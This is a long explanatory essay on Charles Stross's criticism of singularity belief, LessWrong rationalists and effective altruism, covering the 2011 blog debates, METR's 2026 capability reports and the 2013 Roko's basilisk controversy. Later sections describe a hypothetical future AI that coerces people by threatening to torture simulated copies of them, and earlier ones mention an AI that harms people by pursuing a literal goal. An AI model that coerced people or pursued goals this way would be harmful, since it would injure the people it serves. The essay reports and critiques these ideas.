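# Charles Stross on LessWrong rationalists, effective altruism and Roko's basilisk

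## Charles Stross, his blog and the communities he criticised

Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh and runs a blog, Charlie's Diary. Since 2011 he has used the blog to argue against belief in a technological singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving machines exceed human understanding and control. He has also criticised the communities that took the idea seriously, including the rationalists, who gather around the website LessWrong and try to reason better, and the effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many people in both groups think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Stross thinks much of what they believe is religion in technical language.

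Stross is an odd person to make that case, because he wrote one of the best-known novels about the singularity and in the 1990s belonged to the mailing list where many of these ideas developed.

### The singularity and its vocabulary

The current use of the word "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, an American novelist and mathematician. The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks* reports a talk in Washington at which Stross summarised Vinge's idea: at some point scientists create a superhuman AI, the human era ends, and nobody can predict what comes after. Other writers use the word more loosely, for technological progress that speeds up almost without limit. A Strange Horizons review of one of Stross's novels gives both meanings. They are easy to confuse, but evidence that progress in general is slowing down would not refute Vinge's idea, which requires only one sufficiently intelligent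 machine.

A *hard take-off* is a very fast rise of an AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, over days or weeks, say, instead of decades. The usual mechanism is a *seed AI*, which designs a better successor, which designs a better one in turn. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task will also be better at designing machines. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each round of improvement helps with the next. If the gains shrink, progress may level off.

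*Mind uploading* means copying a person's mind into a computer, for example by recording the brain in enough detail to simulate it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described one way to do it, in which a robot surgeon replaces the brain bit by bit with a working simulation while the patient stays awake. Stross still recommended the book and called the thought experiment plausible in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a public conversation on The WELL, one of the oldest online communities.

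### The novels

Stross trained as a pharmacist, hated it, took a second degree in computer science and became the first programmer at a dot-com start-up, as he recounted at length in The WELL's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003). He sold his first story in 1986 but began writing fiction in earnest only around 1998.

Stross's first science fiction novel, *Singularity Sky* (2003), was originally called "Festival of Fools". In the 2005 interview *From Dungeons to Singularity*, he explained that this was too close to the title of another book on the publisher's list, and that the marketing people wanted a new one. He added that readers could learn nothing about the content from the new title. The plot does have a godlike intelligence in the background, but he told the WELL he had put it there partly to get round the singularity, which is a nuisance for anyone writing a space adventure.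 (If superhuman minds decide everything that matters, human characters have little left to do.) One reader in that conversation had enjoyed the book as a parody of transhumanists.

*Accelerando* (2005) grew out of nine magazine stories, beginning with "Lobsters", which Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) dates to 2001. Stross told the news agency AFP in 2025 that he had been trying to capture the "future shock" of his dot-com job. The book follows three generations of one family. Manfred, an inventor, can barely remember who he is without his smart glasses. His daughter Amber uploads her mind and sets off for another star in a tiny ship. Her son Sirhan lives in a solar system that uploaded minds and AIs have largely turned into computing hardware. In the 2005 interview, Stross called the book an exploration of a hard take-off and said it would almost certainly be his only one about a Vingean singularity.

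Stross has given differing accounts of his attitude to the singularity. In 2012 he told the WELL that *Accelerando* was a "non-cynical look at a singularity". Later, posting on the forum Hacker News as cstross, he insisted that nobody should call the book optimistic about technology or AI, since by the end the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in something arguably not alive. The two statements are compatible, because a novelist can take an idea seriously and follow it to a horrible conclusion. But it was an understandable mistake for a reader in 2005 to think that he expected all this to happen. People on LessWrong have argued over the book as a model of how AI might arrive, in a thread titled *accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*. The same plot can count as "hard" for Stross and "slow" for LessWrong, which shows how loose these terms are.

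Stross was already tired of how other writers used the singularity. In a 2008 interview that Canavan (2008) quoted, he complained that it had become "magic pixie dust" that could do anything a plot required. By 2011 he was listing AI for Locus as one of science fiction's stock devices, along with faster-than-light travel and time travel, all of them more or less plausible but things that might never exist.

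Stross then published *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), written with the Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow. Its hero, Huw, is a bad-tempered Welshman who distrusts technology. Most ambitious people have left Earth to join a cloud of transcendent minds around the sun. The cloud occasionally sends back plans for a disruptive invention, and Huw is called to serve on a jury of randomly chosen humans who decide whether to release one. The title is a joke about the Rapture, the belief of some Protestants that the faithful will rise bodily into heaven while everyone else stays behind. People usually credit the phrase to Stross's friend the novelist Ken MacLeod, though Stross says MacLeod got it from somebody else.

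Stross told the WELL that *The Rapture of the Nerds* was partly an argument with *Accelerando*, and that anyone who read the two in order would see how his attitude had changed. He told HuffPost UK that the question behind the book was whether the singularity is a good science fiction idea or only medieval theology "in scientific drag". The book is a gentler satire than its title suggests. When one reader said he had expected something more savage, Stross answered that it is hard to attack today's dreamers in a setting where their dreams have already come true. Stross, who called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", said in the same conversation that he would find it "kind of cool" if it all happened tomorrow.

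### A fellow-traveller of the extropians

The extropians were transhumanists who were active on the internet in the 1990s. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death, and the extropians were also strongly libertarian and very optimistic. They used a mailing list to discuss self-improving AI, freezing the dead for later revival, and settling space. Stross told the WELL that he had been on the list, or an early successor to it, since early 1991, that he first encountered MacLeod there, and that many of the ideas in *Accelerando* came from it.

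Stross was recalling this twenty years later, after he had become a critic, but there is older evidence. *Viridian days* (Stross, 2000), which he posted to the list on 6 January 2000, described a new environmental movement that the novelist Bruce Sterling was trying to start. Stross liked that it was green without being gloomy. He complained of the "dreadful streak of pessimism about human potential" in most green politics, and wondered whether Sterling's movement and extropian ideas together might be changing the culture's basic assumptions. He was still sympathetic three years later, when he told the WELL he would have to call himself a "fellow-traveller" of the extropians. He did not accept all their ideas and thought some of their methods dubious, but he had no quarrel with their goals and principles.

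By his own account, Stross's view changed gradually over years as he grew uneasy about the extropian outlook. Despite its talk of reason, it seemed to him to have the same structure as the Christian expectation of a coming end of the world. He said so on the WELL in 2012, adding that he then went looking for the historical connection. He is an atheist, so the comparison was a criticism.

Fan mail also irritated Stross. His post "Three arguments against the singularity" (2011) opens by describing readers of *Accelerando* who write to him assuming he is a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". The economist Robin Hanson, a former member of the extropians' list, quoted the passage in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A reader there quoted a comment that Stross had left under his own post. In it, Stross wrote that he was not convinced the singularity would never happen,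 but was just "deathly tired" of enthusiasts who wanted to know exactly when they could upload themselves.

So he knew the ideas at first hand, and earlier than most of the people he later criticised. But the people he knew best were the extropians, which makes his experience a weaker basis for criticising the later groups. There was certainly overlap. The essay announcement *a double feature on the extropians* names Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as prominent members of the list, and credits the group with a large influence on rationalism and effective altruism. Stross and Yudkowsky probably read each other's messages. But LessWrong in 2010 had worries that the cheerful, libertarian extropians of 1991 mostly did not share, so a criticism that fits the extropians need not fit their successors.

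### Charlie's Diary

Stross writes his blog, at antipope.org, with "occasional guests", according to its tagline. The guests are mostly other novelists, who fill in when he is travelling or busy. Ian Tregillis did so while Stross was at a convention in Boston, and admitted in *Guest Post at Charlie Stross's Blog* (2013) that he could not resist "such a large audience". Dellamonica announced another stint in *Guest blogging for the AntiPope* (2015).

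Stross's posts are long, opinionated and frequently rude, and they jump between subjects. *The Regicide Report* (Stross, 2026) gave publication details for a new novel. In the months before, he had written about web comics, his eye surgery, the history of human energy use and why company bosses are so keen on chatbots. He often leaves the discussion to his readers. He ended the web comics post by asking for their favourites, and when bad eyesight kept him from writing in November 2025, he told them to talk among themselves.

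Readers comment at length on Stross's blog, and this matters when interpreting his posts. In the 2011 LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, one commenter described the posts as "comment hooks". The thread was about his post on a nineteenth-century Russian forerunner of transhumanism. The commenter noted that Stross might think transhumanism was bunk, sound extrapolation or just good material for fiction, but he never said which. The commenter thought that taking a position would have started a debate about whether Stross was right, while holding back produced a friendly conversation that people enjoyed joining, which was the purpose of the blog. Stross mostly left commenters alone in the threads, like King Log with the frogs in Aesop's fable.

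This is a shrewd reading of that one post but a weaker description of the blog. The commenter admitted not knowing Stross's views from elsewhere, and Stross had stated them quite bluntly a week earlier in "Three arguments". Stross also sometimes joined the discussion himself. His remark about being tired of enthusiasts, which softens the post considerably, appeared only in the comments, so anyone who judges his position by the posts alone will sometimes get it wrong.

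### LessWrong, MIRI and effective altruism

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009. He had spent the previous few years posting essays on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog, about how people fool themselves and how probability theory could help them do it less. The essays moved to the new site and became its core reading. By 2010 the site's members were discussing cognitive biases, decision theory, philosophy and self-improvement, and some were meeting in person. Not all of them shared Yudkowsky's interest in AI, but he hoped that people who learned to think clearly would come to see why it mattered.

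His other project was the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he had concluded that an AI's goals would by default not include human survival, and that a hard take-off would leave no time to correct them. Such an AI could do harm without malice. If its makers told it to make people smile, it might fix everyone's face in a permanent grin, because that would satisfy the instruction and the AI would have no other goal that ruled it out.

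Yudkowsky's answer was what he called *Friendly AI*, an AI that would preserve human values even while rewriting itself. Writing down those values is hard because people disagree about them and change their minds. In 2004 he therefore proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The institute hoped to solve the mathematics before anyone built a seed AI without it. His view was quite different from that of the fans who pestered Stross about their upload date. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to do wonderful things, such as ending disease and ageing, but he thought disaster would follow if nobody did this work.

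Effective altruism developed alongside the rationalist community but had different origins. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries should give far more to the distant poor. Two former hedge fund analysts started GiveWell in 2007 to compare charities by how much good a donation did. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

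Both movements favoured numerical reasoning, and they soon had members, donors and arguments in common. Some effective altruists moved from malaria nets to AI because of simple arithmetic. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and far more if future generations count. Many others distrust that argument and stay with global health or animal welfare, so criticism of the AI wing does not necessarily apply to the whole movement.

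Sums like this remind critics of *Pascal's wager*. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite and what one gives up by believing is finite. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite loss. The resemblance is only partial here because 8,000 lives is a finite number. It gets closer as the stakes grow and the probabilities shrink, and is closer still in Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Stross discussed the thought experiment in 2013.

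By then he knew the site itself at least slightly. A LessWrong member who interviewed him by email in 2011 mentioned in parentheses that Stross sometimes read it.

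## The 2011 posts against the singularity and the replies to them

The LessWrong member had emailed both Stross and Robin Hanson over a weekend in June 2011. Hanson said he disliked email interviews, but Stross answered. A few days later both men published posts doubting the singularity, and the member did not think this was a coincidence.

Stross's post "Three arguments against the singularity" is dated 22 June. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces it with a long thread of readers' comments. His short version was that Santa Claus doesn't exist. In the longer version, Stross admits that he can't prove that a hard take-off won't happen, that uploading won't work, or that we aren't living in a simulation, because nobody has really attempted any of these things. He can only guess how likely they are, and he thinks the prospects are poor.

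### Machines that serve

Stross's argument about AI starts from Vinge's assumption that superhuman AI will develop from AI with roughly human abilities. Stross thinks that intermediate step is unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of the human body and persisted because it helped our ancestors survive. Much of what comes with it is useless to a machine or its owner. People want a computer that can take a hint, but they don't want it to sleep, sulk or have plans of its own. Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue about the destination, or his robot housekeeper to spend all its time watching sport.

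Stross also worried that if consciousness is what makes human life valuable, a conscious program may have rights, and switching it off may be murder. He thought society might restrict research on such programs, as it restricts destructive research on human embryos.

He also described a way round the problem, which he credited to the novelist Karl Schroeder and used in his own novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage project their sense of self onto an outside object. Designers might build an AI that similarly placed its "self" in the person it looked after and perceived that person's needs as its own. It might still harm its owner by accident, but Stross wrote that it would be no more likely to make itself superintelligent than a person's hand is to go off on its own.

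Commenters on LessWrong attacked this last step, arguing that an AI does not have to care about itself to gain from becoming smarter. Suppose a machine wants only to keep one old man healthy. It would do that better if it knew more medicine and could plan further ahead, so its goal gives it a reason to improve itself. One commenter cited *Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, to argue that borrowing no goals from humans would not make a machine safe. The objection seems right for Stross's own design. It shows that selflessness wouldn't stop the machine from trying to improve itself, though not that the machine would succeed.

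A reader of the blog raised a simpler objection. Stross had said that such an AI would no more turn on its owner than you or I would shoot ourselves, but the reader pointed out that suicide is a leading cause of death among young men.

The other complaint on LessWrong was that Stross and his readers confused intelligence with consciousness. A program can be extremely good at reaching a goal without having feelings about it. The worries that cars might have moods or that software might be murdered are reasons not to build a conscious machine, but they don't apply to a superhuman machine that isn't conscious. Also, someone may build a thing even if most people don't want it. A blog reader signing as Simon said he could name half a dozen people who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences. Including me."

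Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias was the most damaging because he granted most of what Stross had said. He called the post a bit of a rant, "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He agreed that designers would make AI helpful and leave out human failings where they could, and said most thoughtful believers in the singularity would agree too. But he argued that this had little bearing on when AI would arrive, how fast it would improve, whether one project would keep the gains to itself, or how fast the economy would then grow. He thought Stross could have said something interesting about those questions if Stross had been less anxious not to be taken for a fan.

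The dispute then spread to other blogs. Alex Knapp, writing at Forbes, also doubted human-level AI, because he thought we were unlikely to design an artificial intelligence without knowing how intelligence works in the brain. The transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov answered that engineers had not needed to copy a bird to build an aeroplane, or a horse to build a car. In a second reply, which Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* quoted, he argued that people are bad at most kinds of thinking. He said they treat fatal plane crashes as thousands of times more likely than they are, whereas an AI could follow the rules of probability from the start.

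A LessWrong commenter thought Anissimov had missed the point. Everyone agreed that AI need not imitate people, the commenter argued, but building it another way might be harder than understanding the brain. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, was as far from a working machine as a computer with infinite memory is from a real one.

Later work on AI supports Anissimov on the main point, since the developers of today's language models made great progress without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. But they trained the models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is a kind of imitation, and the models do not follow probability theory as naturally as he had hoped.

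A reader in the blog's thread also made a better sceptical argument than the one in the post. The reader observed that Stross had only considered AI based on a human template, and argued that self-improvement might be very hard for any AI, because it would have to raise its own intelligence quickly, with no model to work from and without breaking itself. Stross replied "Yup" and added that a newly built human-level AI would probably spend its first few months emitting noise and trying to eat its left foot, like any other baby.

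### Uploading and the soul

Stross was less sceptical about uploading. He said it was not obviously impossible unless you think mind and body are separate substances. His objections were about what would happen if it worked.

One was religious. A successful upload would suggest that the mind is a pattern in the brain and needs no immortal soul. That would threaten people who believe their dead relatives are in heaven, and Stross expected them to fight it harder than they fight abortion. By the end of the post he was calling this fight "a holy war to end holy wars".

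The blog's readers spent much of the thread on this claim. Most who discussed it, several of them religious, thought Stross was wrong and argued that theology could adapt. A church could decide that the soul moves into the computer with the mind, or that it goes to God and leaves a soulless copy behind. Some Christians have never believed in a separate soul, and expect God to recreate the dead on Judgement Day. A Buddhist might ask why anyone so attached to the self wanted more of it. Stross replied that it takes a sophisticated mind to reconcile uploading with an afterlife, and one Christian reader agreed that ordinary churchgoers would be less relaxed about it than theologians.

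On LessWrong, a commenter objected that China, Japan and South Korea were overwhelmingly secular and could develop uploading whatever American churches thought. Another pointed out that Christianity is very common in South Korea. The main objection still holds, because opponents of uploading would have to win almost everywhere to keep it from spreading. Abortion is a poor precedent for that, since its opponents have not come close to stopping it worldwide, though it has provoked some violence.

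Stross's practical objection to uploading was stronger. He quoted a 1993 essay in which Moravec described a universe full of fast, streamlined AIs. Moravec wrote that a human mind that still needed a simulated body and scenery would plod through it like a deep-sea diver among dolphins, and would face economic pressure to discard its human parts. Stross added that people evolved with bodies in a living environment, so the hard part of uploading might be the body and its surroundings.

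LessWrong commenters answered that anyone able to simulate a brain could simulate a body too, and that uploads could retrain their senses. Hanson agreed with Moravec that unmodified human minds would lose out in the long run. He asked whether uploads would arrive before powerful AI, and how long they would dominate if they did. The question matters because uploads could produce a singularity by themselves. A million copies of one good engineer, running at high speed, could do it without any of them being cleverer than the original.

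### Living in a simulation

The third argument concerns Nick Bostrom's claim that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will greatly outnumber the originals, and we are probably among the simulated. Stross said this was unfalsifiable because neither he nor anyone else inside a simulation could disprove it. He could see its appeal as an afterlife without a god. He also suspected that anyone capable of running such a simulation would have better things to do than study ancestors as primitive as us.

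Hanson replied that a small fraction of a vast number can still be large. If we have a trillion descendants and only one in a million simulates our history, there will be a million simulated histories and one real one. Lack of interest defeats the argument only if it is almost universal. But Hanson's arithmetic doesn't make the claim testable, and one LessWrong commenter thought Stross was largely right about it. The commenter couldn't see why Stross had bothered, since nobody treats the simulation argument as a reason to expect a singularity soon. Another guessed that Stross was attacking a set of beliefs that the same people tended to hold.

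Stross did not rule out any of the three ideas, but he thought it unwise to live as though they would arrive in his lifetime. One blog reader had been ready to disagree at length until he reached that conclusion, and then found he had nothing to argue with.

Much of the thread was off topic. Readers discussed the electricity bill for robot servants, and whether computers were already intelligent and confiding in cats. When a libertarian explained Stross's own politics to him, Stross replied "Piss off". Someone else asked about existential risks and how he would give $100,000 to charity. Stross thought $100,000 was an awkward amount. With $100 he would roll a die to choose among Médecins Sans Frontières, Amnesty International, a digital rights group, the writers' organisation PEN, the Edinburgh Dog and Cat Home, and a round of drinks at the pub.

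### "Federov's Rapture"

About a week later Stross published "Federov's Rapture", about the Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian Nikolai Fyodorov. The passages that Futurismic quoted describe a man appalled by how little people loved one another. Fyodorov thought that loving one's ancestors meant grieving for them, and that real grief required literally raising them from the dead. He concluded that humanity should unite against death, achieve immortality and resurrect everyone who had ever lived. This would crowd the Earth, so people would have to settle the oceans and space. Stross called these writings one of the taproots of extropian thought.

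Boing Boing (2011) ended its report by asking readers to decide whether this ancestry should affect our view of transhumanism. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, the LessWrong thread about the post, several commenters said it should not. They called the argument guilt by association, if it was an argument at all. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Another parodied the argument by reasoning that the Enlightenment grew out of the Reformation and Luther was a vicious antisemite, so anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is antisemitic.

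The parodies are fair up to a point. Kepler looked for mathematical order in the heavens partly because he thought God was a geometer. Astronomers accept his laws because they fit observations, so his theology no longer matters.

But the origin of a belief does matter when the belief has little else to support it. People often take an idea seriously because many clever people believe it. Their agreement is evidence only if they would have been less likely to believe the idea if it were false. If they inherited it from a religion, or need it because they are afraid of dying, they would probably believe it either way, and their agreement isn't evidence. The idea might still be true, but we have to look at the arguments to find out.

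Stross's point about Fyodorov is a problem for a transhumanist who feels sure that history is heading towards immortality but can't say why. It doesn't affect I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines, which doesn't depend on who believes it. Stross would also have to show that the idea passed from Fyodorov to the extropians, because people who don't want to die could easily have come up with it independently.

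The same thread discussed a paper by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord that treated belief in the singularity as fideism, faith that does not rest on reason. A commenter replied that most believers on LessWrong thought they needed evidence and thought they had it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". This answers the charge of fideism well, though people can sincerely think they have evidence and still believe something because they want to. Stross restated his religious argument in 2017.

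### The email interview

In the interview extracts that the LessWrong member posted, Stross said that human intelligence depended heavily on the body and that nobody yet understood its basis in the brain. He therefore compared asking about runaway AI to asking in 1901, when people were debating powered flight, whether a flapping aircraft would eventually lay eggs. He thought the question about AI rested on several doubtful assumptions.

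The member asked what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. Stross suggested a good working simulation of a neuron and a rough functional model of the whole brain and nervous system. Alternatively, he said, he would start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition if someone showed him a household robot that could clean a toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans. He meant that tasks people find trivial are often very hard for machines. A LessWrong commenter supported him with a long account of toilet cleaning, in which the robot has to cope with bowls of different shapes and colours, bolt covers that come loose, a shag rug on the lid, and magazines that it must move and put back.

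Stross was much more worried about biology. Australian researchers had modified the mousepox virus and accidentally made it far deadlier, which suggested to him that humanity could be wiped out quickly and cheaply. He was terrified that "some idiot" might release a version of the common cold that made the immune system attack the body. Many effective altruists also worry about engineered pandemics, so he was closer to the people he was mocking than the tone of his posts suggests.

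Three years later Stross published guest posts on his blog by another sceptic, the novelist Ramez Naam. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) summarised Naam's first post as mainly arguing that the singularity isn't twenty years away and is unlikely to be the "nerd rapture" many people assume. The second, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", was about the speed of a take-off, the subject Hanson had wanted Stross to address. One admirer of both writers replied that the singularity was closer than Naam thought, but that the answer depended on a series of probabilities nobody knew precisely.

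### The forecasts in late 2026

Stross ended "Three arguments" with a forecast, which Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted the same day. He predicted no hard take-off, no slow take-off and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst". Instead, he expected "increasingly solicitous machines" that would sense and respond to our needs, with the intelligence of a serving hand rather than a commanding brain.

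Stross's description of solicitous machines was very good for 2011. Chatbots now respond to hints, handle vague instructions and are, if anything, too accommodating.

The rest has gone badly. On 20 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR mainly measures how long a task, timed by how long skilled humans take to do it, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 that was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the figure is growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months.

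In a report of 5 November on AI research at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Stross ruled out a slow take-off as well as a hard one over days or weeks, and this does look like the beginning of a slow one.

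Stross wrongly assumed that a machine would have to want to improve itself. Anthropic's researchers wanted better models and used AI to help make them, so a perfectly obedient machine was enough. Hanson had seen this gap in 2011, when he said that we could infer little about AI's speed from its helpfulness.

Stross's toilet test was misleading for a similar reason. It fitted his belief that intelligence depends on a body, but METR's tasks are largely software, and a machine doesn't need hands to speed up AI research. Someone who watched only household robots for a warning would have missed most of this. Stross had also told readers in 2011 that chipmakers were close to the atomic limit on circuit size. One reader replied that computers could use more processors in parallel. Stross rightly corrected his definition of Moore's law, but AI developers have since done roughly what the reader suggested,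 on an enormous scale.

He had added that we would risk disaster only if we harboured "self-destructive impulses". In 2026 METR also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an essay excerpted in oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026), the attack consisted of a vast number of blind attempts, one of which had some success, with no mind or malice behind them. If so, an AI can do damage even when it isn't rebelling and its owner doesn't want it to.

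### "Barnum's Law of CEOs"

Stross has not been persuaded. In "Barnum's Law of CEOs", posted on 9 December 2025, he wrote that language models are not intelligent and set out to explain why company bosses were forcing them on their staff. He cited a survey of about 7,000 professionals in which 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of other employees.

His hypothesis begins with Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's description of a chief executive as a tie-breaker. Staff settle what they can, and the disputes nobody else can resolve go to the CEO. CEOs therefore spend much of their time listening to arguments and choosing between them. Language models are very good at producing plausible arguments, so a CEO mistakes the models for intelligence and assumes they must be just as useful to everyone else.

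Stross's evidence that they are not was a METR trial that found programmers were 19% slower with AI. According to Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, took tasks from their own open-source projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. This is awkward for Stross's theory, because the programmers in his main piece of evidence overrated AI too. If they make the same mistake as CEOs, it can't be peculiar to the way CEOs spend their day.

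The trial was also getting old. It used tools from the first half of 2025, and METR had begun a larger one that August. METR (2026) explained in February that the new trial ran into trouble because more and more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones who gained least from AI, so the results probably understate the benefit. *AI coding tools and productivity* reports an 18% speed-up for ten programmers who returned from the first trial, and 4% for 47 new ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned readers not to treat the 18% as a finding, since METR itself considered the data unreliable. According to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR did think AI was likely helping programmers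 more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though the experiment was only very weak evidence of how much more.

Stross had a real result but stated it too broadly. A slowdown among 16 experts working on code they knew well did not show that language models reduce programmers' productivity in general, and METR's November reports make that general claim much harder to believe now.

He returned to the subject in August 2026, in a post about why he doesn't use AI in his writing. In the passage quoted on oook.info, he saw no reason to think language models were sentient, calling them "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment". He said people imagine a mind behind the text because they evolved to look for intentions everywhere. He may be right, but this is the same issue that was raised on LessWrong in 2011, and a machine can do 27 hours of a person's work without feeling anything.

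## The 2013 post on Roko's basilisk and whether its argument works

On 23 February 2013 Stross wrote "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU", a post about a future AI that tortures people who knew it might exist and did too little to help create it. LessWrong's moderators had been trying to suppress the idea for two and a half years. In 2011 Stross had argued mostly with Moravec, Bostrom and his own fans, but this idea came from LessWrong, although most people there had rejected it.

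### What Roko posted

In July 2010 Roko was a prolific and respected LessWrong user and an intern at the Singularity Institute. On 22 July he wrote about people who felt they should give everything they could to preventing human extinction, and whose partners objected. He followed this the next day with "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gives the fullest account. The wiki's contributors debunk pseudoscience and plainly dislike LessWrong, but they quote Roko at length.

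The AI in Roko's argument is the benevolent one that Yudkowsky hoped to build. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could end death would save many lives by arriving a little sooner. It would arrive sooner if everyone who understood its importance gave all their spare money to the cause, and they might do that if they expected the AI to punish them otherwise. Roko therefore feared that it might commit to punishing donors who had held back, perhaps "the least generous half". Some of them would be dead by then, so the AI would punish simulated copies. People who had never heard of the problem would be safe, since a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it.

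That last condition gave the idea its name. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and reading Roko's post was supposed to put the reader in danger.

Roko proposed escaping the threat by buying a lottery ticket. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky accepts, every possible draw happens in some branch of reality. Someone who buys a ticket and firmly resolves to donate the winnings will therefore give a fortune in at least one branch, which might satisfy the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure". He also concluded, more sensibly, that designers should change the planned AI so that it couldn't threaten people trying to prevent extinction.

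### What the argument assumes

Roko's AI doesn't exist yet and can't send a threat into the past, so the argument depends on *acausal blackmail*, in which the blackmailer and the victim predict each other without any contact.

The reasoning comes from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever is inside. But people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, you should take only the opaque box, because you should choose as if you were also settling what the predictor's model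 of you will choose. Roko applied this to threats, arguing that if you and a future AI can model each other, its policy on punishment might affect what you do today.

The AI must also be able to reconstruct a close copy of you from whatever records survive, and you must care about that copy as you care about yourself. Yudkowsky held this view of personal identity. RationalWiki traces it to the extropians' mailing list, which Stross had read. Finally, the AI must gain something by carrying out the punishment.

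A long list of conditions makes the story improbable. If there are six, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being true if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is one in a million. Yudkowsky had warned his own readers that each added detail makes a story less likely, even though it often makes the story more convincing.

### The ban

Yudkowsky replied furiously, calling Roko an idiot and telling him not to think about superintelligences blackmailing him in enough detail to give them a motive. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* quotes another part of the reply, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "you have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought" and complained that Roko had not been clever enough to keep quiet about it.

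Within four hours he had deleted the post and all the discussion. He explained in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and he banned the topic. The anthropologist Beth Singler later quoted the notice in *Don't read this post* (2016). The ban lasted until October 2015.

Suppressing discussion of the basilisk worked very badly. Moderators periodically removed comments that mentioned it, which made people curious. One user threatened to retaliate for each deletion by emailing right-wing bloggers, hoping to make some harmful regulation slightly more likely and so raise the risk of a catastrophe. Roko deleted everything he had written and left. He returned a few months later to say he wished he had never come across any of these ideas. The comments that moderators deleted included many good refutations, which frightened people could no longer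 read. Some of these people emailed RationalWiki's editors for help.

### Stross's post and the great-great-grandmother

Stross linked to RationalWiki's article and relied on its hostile summary. One of the article's contributors complained about the link on LessWrong, in *Open thread, February 15-28, 2013* (2013), saying that the article had not been ready for so many visitors and was still terrible after the contributor had spent days desperately fixing it.

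Gwern, a well-known LessWrong writer, complained in the same open thread that Stross had called the community "Calvinist", which Gwern found hilarious. The label fits only in part, because Calvin taught that God chooses whom to save regardless of what they do, whereas Roko's AI would judge people entirely by what they did. But some Calvinists behaved well in the hope of finding signs that God had already chosen them, which is rather like taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Stross returned to the basilisk's resemblance to Protestantism in a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the future*.

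Gwern also estimated that Stross's post would introduce at least 100,000 people to the basilisk over the following year, and that they would think it patent nonsense. Another commenter said some of Stross's readers thought Roko had stumbled on the institute's secret motive. A third said two long-standing critics of LessWrong had written most of the comments about the basilisk on Stross's blog, largely by pasting old remarks. Stross later added his own analysis to the post. One LessWrong user called the analysis rubbish and said Stross didn't know how decision theory works.

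Stross's best point in that analysis, which RationalWiki quotes, is that if the AI descends from a seed AI, people alive today will have only a very indirect role in creating it. He wrote that holding any of them deeply responsible for its late arrival would be "like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother" for not foreseeing what her descendants would produce.

This is right as an argument about what people deserve. Someone who kept part of their income did something minor and far removed from the result, and nobody deserves torture for that. The comparison is slightly off, because Hitler's great-great-grandmother had no idea what was coming and Roko's AI would punish only people who did, but keeping some of your money isn't monstrous even if you know it might help a little.

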